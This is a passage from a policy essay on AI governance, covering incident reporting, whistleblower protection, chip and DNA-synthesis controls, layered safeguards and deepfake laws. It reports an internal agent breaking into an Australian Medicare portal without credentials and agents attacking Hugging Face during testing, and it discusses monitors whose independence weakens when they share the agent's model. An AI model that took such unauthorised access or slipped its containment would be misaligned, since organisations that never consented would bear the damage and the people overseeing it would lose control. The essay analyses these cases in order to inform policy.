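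Staff can warn officials about a danger that their employer won't report. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who notices a danger while doing other work has to rely on more general whistleblower law, which mostly protects reports of lawbreaking and so may not cover a practice that is dangerous but legal. EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

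Embedded evaluators could notice a problem even earlier, while a model is still in training. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The Associated Press reported later that month that Trump and six technology companies had signed an accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight. No court can enforce the accord. How useful these commitments are to governments depends on whom the evaluators and auditors may tell. An auditor who reports only to the board may improve the company's decisions without informing officials.

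### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

An incident in June 2026 provides dates for measuring these delays. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, it read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

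The breach occurred on 18 June in American time, early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

| Event | Australian date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
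| OpenAI has recorded the breach internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Agency confirms the flaw | 15 September | 88 |
| Prime minister's office learns of the breach | About 19 September | 92 |
| Prime minister announces it | 24 September | 97 |

Both OpenAI and the agency could have detected the breach much earlier. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed what Information Age describes as billions of test and training runs, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Without that attack, perhaps nobody would have looked for the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia is investigating why its systems missed the intrusion.

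The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI for taking so long to notify his government. Of the 83 days before the email, at most 54 passed before OpenAI discovered the breach and at least 29 passed afterwards. A duty to report within 15 days of discovery would have brought the notice forward by at least two weeks, to 27 August at the latest. A 72-hour duty would have brought it forward by at least 26 days. Neither duty would have made OpenAI discover the breach sooner, because the deadline starts only when the company knows. Earlier discovery would have required closer monitoring of the agents or of the portal.

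SB 53's reporting duty probably didn't apply, since the breach injured nobody and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. Even if it had applied, the report would have gone to California rather than Australia. A separate duty to notify the victim would fill that gap. It should also specify a contact, because OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff didn't see it for almost 36 hours.

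This is a single case, and researchers can measure the delay only for incidents that someone discovers, so the typical delay could be longer. The delay could also be shorter when the victim notices the attack first, as Hugging Face did.

### Does Collingridge's dilemma apply to AI?

The Medicare case supports the first half of Collingridge's argument, since OpenAI learned what its agent would do only after the agent did it. The second half, that control is costly and slow by the time the effects are known, applies less well to a model that runs on the developer's own servers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too flattering. Testing before release hadn't stopped the update, but users soon complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within four days.

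A model becomes harder to withdraw once people depend on it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from its chatbot, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many people objected. A hospital or bank that had built its software around a model would have stronger reasons to object. This is the growing difficulty that Collingridge described, although a company can often reduce it by offering a similar model instead.

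Published weights fit the dilemma much better, because the developer gives up most of its control before many people have used the model. The developer could learn more first by offering the model through its own servers for several months and publishing the weights only if no serious problem appears. Researchers who need the weights would have to wait, and some misuse would still appear only after publication.

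That approach resembles Collingridge's own advice. Genus and Stirling explain that he wanted decision-makers to keep their options open and favour technologies whose mistakes they could correct. Renting out chips instead of selling them also keeps options open.

Later scholars have questioned whether regulators simply move from early ignorance to late knowledge. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) doubts that the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power still hold. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the conflict between knowledge and control goes deeper than timing. AI companies replace their models every few months, so regulators can use what they learned from one model when they set rules for the next. Genus and Stirling likewise argue that experience of similar decisions can help prevent big mistakes even when nobody yet understands the particular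 technology. Such experience is less useful when a new model has an ability that no earlier one had. Regulators also gain it slowly for effects that take years to appear, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Withdrawing one model would do little about those effects if its competitors stayed on sale.

A regulator also needs the power to act on what it knows. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A company that runs the model itself could comply the same day, but a recall order would achieve little once the weights were public.

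## How do controls at several points work together?

Even when a model's weights can no longer be recalled, people who want to misuse the model may still need other things, such as chips to run it or a supplier of laboratory materials. Governments can control several of these at once. Each control adds less when people can easily find a substitute for what it restricts.

### Can researchers replace chips?

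Restricting one input has little effect if a developer can easily replace it with another, but if the developer needs both together, the scarcer one limits progress. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If researchers' wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, and a company responds by using 2 percent more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Two inputs are substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At zero, a company can use them only in fixed proportions, such as one driver per taxi.

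*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between staff and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The paper used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Its baseline estimate was 2.58, which implies that the two inputs are strong substitutes. Its second estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the paper's model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that the inputs are close to perfect complements.

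The estimates differ because they are based on different measures of the input. The baseline uses raw computing. Its price fell steeply relative to wages and companies used far more of it per employee, which suggests that they were substituting computing for staff. The second estimate uses the number of experiments close in size to the company's leading models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that extra staff could not replace the experiments.

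The data aren't good enough to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments stayed constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The baseline has better data, but if it described research correctly, accounting for model size should not have changed the answer.

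The difference matters for policy. Suppose chip controls halve a developer's compute, and that compute and staff previously contributed equally to its research. With an elasticity of 2.58, its research effort would fall by about 27 percent, and it could make up the loss by employing 62 percent more researchers. With an elasticity of zero, its research effort would halve, and employing more researchers would not help.

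If the baseline is right, American chip controls would work much better alongside restrictions on talent. But China trains many of its own researchers, so the United States can do little to restrict them. If the second estimate is right, chip controls matter more and visa refusals add little, because the researchers would lack chips anyway.

AI that does research would change this, because in Whitfill and Wu's model the chips that run it supply labour as well as experiments. A chip shortage would then reduce both. If research tasks are complements, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes, the tasks that only people can do would hold back the rest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a shortage of good data could slow progress, though it cites work suggesting that better algorithms get more out of the same data.

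### Two checks and a way around both

Controls on model use can also reinforce one another. Suppose a company checks its customers' identities and filters their requests, and each check misses 10 percent of harmful users. If the checks are independent, 10 percent of that 10 percent, or 1 percent of harmful users, get past both.

Now suppose that 30 percent of harmful users avoid both checks by running an open-weight model on their own machines:

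share that gets through = 0.30 + (0.70 × 0.10 × 0.10) = 0.307, or about 31 percent

| Controls | Harmful users who get through |
|---|---|
| Two checks, nobody avoids them | 1% |
| Two checks, 30% avoid both | 31% |
| One check, 30% avoid it | 37% |
| Two checks that each miss only 1%, 30% avoid both | 30% |
| Two original checks, 15% avoid both | 16% |
| Two original checks, 30% avoid both, plus a third check that covers everyone and misses 20% | 6% |

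Making both checks ten times better reduces the total by less than one percentage point, because neither affects the people who use the open-weight model. Halving the number of those people nearly halves the total. A third check that misses one harmful user in five reduces the total even more, if users of every model must pass it.

The 1 percent figure also depends on the checks failing independently. A biologist with bad intentions would pass an identity check, and a filter might mistake the same person's requests for ordinary professional work. If the second check missed half of those who got past the first, 5 percent would get past both.

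Mistakes about honest users also add up, so two checks that each wrongly stop 1 percent of them stop about 2 percent together. Refusing a user only when both checks flag them would cut the company's wrongful refusals to 0.01 percent. But 19 percent of the harmful users who face the checks would then get through, since they would need to pass only one.

### The least-cost avoider

Each check costs money. Tort law, which lets victims of harm claim compensation, has a principle for deciding who should pay. It assigns liability to the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply and effectively.

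Curl and Rozenshtein apply the principle to a case in which a user relies on false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company offering it could have added warnings, the platform that distributed the information could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. People will disagree about which option was cheapest. They may also think that one party had a duty to act even if another could have done so for less.

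The cost of preventing harm at one point also depends on what others do to prevent it, since a warning prevents less harm when the model already has safeguards. The party that could prevent a harm at the lowest cost may also be hard to find. A fraudster could prevent a fraud at no cost by not committing it, but holding him responsible doesn't help a victim who can't find him.

Curl and Rozenshtein still consider the principle a useful starting point. Under it, developers and the companies that build products on their models would be responsible for unpredictable failures, and users for deliberate misuse. For material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, they suggest joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the full damages from any one of the companies responsible.

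### A rival state's military

Ordinary courts cannot punish a foreign army, so liability is of little use against it. Curl and Rozenshtein think controls on chips and cloud computing are more valuable in such cases, because a few companies can refuse to supply the buyer.

How effective these controls are depends on what the army wants. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between frontier targets, the most advanced models at any given time, and fixed-capability targets, which are particular abilities. Frontier models keep getting more expensive to train, while a given ability becomes cheaper to reproduce every year. Chip controls can limit who builds the huge clusters that leading models need, but they can't stop somebody from running eight chips in a basement.

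Chip controls therefore suit a government that wants to limit how many leading models a rival can train and run. They do much less to stop the rival's army from using a small drone-guidance system or downloading an open-weight model. They also deprive civilian businesses of chips and reduce foreign equipment makers' sales. Smuggling replaces about a fifth of the purchases the controls block, according to the rough estimate in the section on chips.

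Controls on rented computing close one gap, but chips made in China avoid the rules on both sales and rental, much as the open-weight model in the example above bypasses more than one control. The best reason to restrict chipmaking equipment as well is that, of these controls, only this one affects China's own production.

### A lone user and a pathogen

When someone asks a chatbot for help with a dangerous virus, the first control is the developer's filters. These cover users of the best-protected models, though they wrongly refuse biologists more often than other people. They don't cover anyone who runs an open-weight model. Filtering the training data gives some protection against misuse of open-weight models, until someone adds the missing knowledge.

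It is uncertain how much harm the filters prevent, because a novice needs hands-on skill as well as good advice. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* (2026) describes an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of a 2025 laboratory study in which novices had help from language models. The models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the novices' only obstacle. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, which would weaken the protection that incorrect advice provides.

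Most attempts to build a virus from its genetic sequence would also require synthetic DNA, whichever model gave the instructions. Companies that sell it can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and investigate the customer if they find a match. This screening is the third check in the table and is outside the AI development chain.

Until recently, screening orders for synthetic DNA was voluntary in the United States. Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, calls this "largely an honor system" (Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, 2026). Screening costs money and delays some orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the business. One such supplier can undo the screening done by all the others, much as one unprotected model can undo the safeguards on other models.

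The White House issued a stricter policy on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA
- verify their customers
- report suspicious orders
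- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory. New synthesizers must block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

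The rule's main gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals don't have to comply. A lone user is unlikely to have a federal research grant, so the rule will reach them only if suppliers decide to screen everyone. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would require gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a similar House bill and cover every supplier in the American market.

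*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays, in Chinese, a Science report in which biosecurity experts called the policy a step forward but listed other limits. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it applies only in the United States and leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use. She added that people can alter DNA without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that the federal standards institute, NIST, would have the money to do its part.

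Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about foreign suppliers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives, and foreign companies may adopt American standards to keep selling in the United States.

Common standards could also give suppliers the same weakness. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them. If the list omits a threat, every supplier that relies on it may fail to flag orders for it. Gammack warns that comparing orders with known pathogens will become less reliable as AI designs sequences that look unlike anything in nature. NIST plans to test screening systems by attacking them, which should reveal some of these failures before criminals exploit them.

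### An agent that exceeds its instructions during testing

Customer checks and rules that take effect at release could not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face during a test. The developer can prevent such an attack most easily, because it chooses what the agents can connect to and can stop the test.

Containing a test places almost no burden on outsiders. It takes the developer more time and prevents its agents from practising on the real internet, which may make the test less realistic. If the developer's precautions fail, however, the damage falls on organisations that never agreed to take part.

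The developer can add layers of control by isolating the agent and having a separate system monitor it. These layers are less independent if the monitor is another copy of the agent's model, since both copies may misjudge the same action. A rule for large American developers also does not cover similar tests run by others, such as a foreign company or a small team with an open-weight model.

Even strict containment of AI agents leaves existing weaknesses in other systems. The Australian Medicare portal had a flaw that a human attacker might also have found. Fixing that flaw protects the portal from every developer's agents, but a government that relied on such fixes alone would have to repair a very large number of systems.

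### Sexual images of real people

A model can't determine whether a real person consented to a sexual image, so the most precise control on these images begins with a complaint from the person shown. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request, and Curl and Rozenshtein report that nearly every state has its own law against sexual deepfakes.

These laws place few restrictions on people who make lawful images, as long as complaints are honest. A false complaint can get a lawful picture removed, and a platform with two days to decide may find it safer to delete than to investigate. Illegal images can still spread through private messages and websites abroad. Victims also have to discover the images themselves, and by then other people may have seen and copied them.

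An earlier control would help with that delay. The owner of an image generator could refuse to make nude pictures from uploaded photographs of real people, and most users would lose very little. People could still use open-weight generators to get around this, but a platform can remove the resulting images on the same terms as any others. Companies don't need a complaint before acting on sexual images of children, so every company in the chain can refuse them.

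### Denying an ability or preparing for it

DNA screening and repairs to public websites work even if the attacker has an unrestricted model. Toner and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put much more effort into such measures and less into preventing people from getting dangerous abilities.

Toner compares AI with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She expects a permanent ban on a given AI ability to become similarly intrusive and ineffective. She still sees value in a temporary delay because it gives society time to adapt. Governments could use that time, she suggests, to train power grid operators to resist AI-driven attacks, develop vaccines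 that work against many viruses, and stockpile protective equipment.

Narayanan and Kapoor call this resilience and argue for it in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that restricting access makes society brittle, because a single leak of model weights can defeat the whole defence. Their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), gives an example from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders adopted these programs, partly because they had better access to the systems being tested, and security improved. They concede that the internet's early years were painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

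The strongest reply is that society can't absorb some harms. A company can restore its files after an attack, but vaccines developed during a pandemic come too late for the people who have already died. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend strengthening defences wherever possible but treat nuclear weapons as an exception. An essay from AEI, a Washington think tank, goes further and argues that policing and resilience stop being enough as more people gain the means to cause destruction.

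The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view that advanced AI will spread slowly. If it spreads quickly, defenders will have less time to prepare. Toner herself thinks adaptation could fail if several new threats arrived within a few years. She also limits her argument to misuse by people and is less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

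Most of these positions allow for both restrictions and adaptation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) presents adaptation as a complement to restrictions, which become less feasible as more developers build advanced AI. For hacking, resilience deserves most of the effort, because repairing a flaw protects against anyone who might exploit it. For pathogens, the possible death toll justifies narrow restrictions on models as well, even if they only delay the threat. Gronvall's preferred investments in vaccines and hospital preparedness would also help against a natural outbreak.

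Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience has a practical weakness. It requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and companies to act together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. The new DNA policy already shows this weakness, since NIST's duties depend on funding it may not get.

### Who gets the power to refuse

Restricting a few companies is easier partly because it leaves the decision to a few people. Curl and Rozenshtein note that limiting dangerous abilities often requires this kind of centralisation. Centralisation raises concerns about the power of companies as well as government. Concentrated industries can gain enough lobbying power to weaken the agencies that supervise them, and a licensing system that only the largest developers can satisfy would add to that power.

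Concentration can also make technical failures worse. Narayanan and Kapoor compare reliance on a few AI models to the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when one worm could infect computers everywhere. They add that if only a few companies have the expertise to build leading models, only those companies' researchers will have the access needed for safety research.

Dispersing control has its own dangers. Competing developers may cut spending on safety, and regulators find it harder to supervise dozens of companies than five. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that central control might help contain a superintelligent AI, although they think it would worsen the risks they consider more likely.

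They worry more that restrictions will expand. If a government limits access to commercial models and open-weight models soon catch up, the government will have a reason to restrict those too, and then perhaps the researchers who build them. They ask supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop. Lawfare adds that when the standards for approving a model are secret, a company's relations with officials may matter as much as the model's safety.

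Legislators could reduce these dangers by publishing the criteria for a refusal, allowing appeals to a court and giving each restriction an expiry date. The expiry date matters most when a restriction covers a fixed ability. As that ability becomes cheaper to reproduce, officials have to watch more people to enforce the same rule, and they should have to make a new case for those wider powers.
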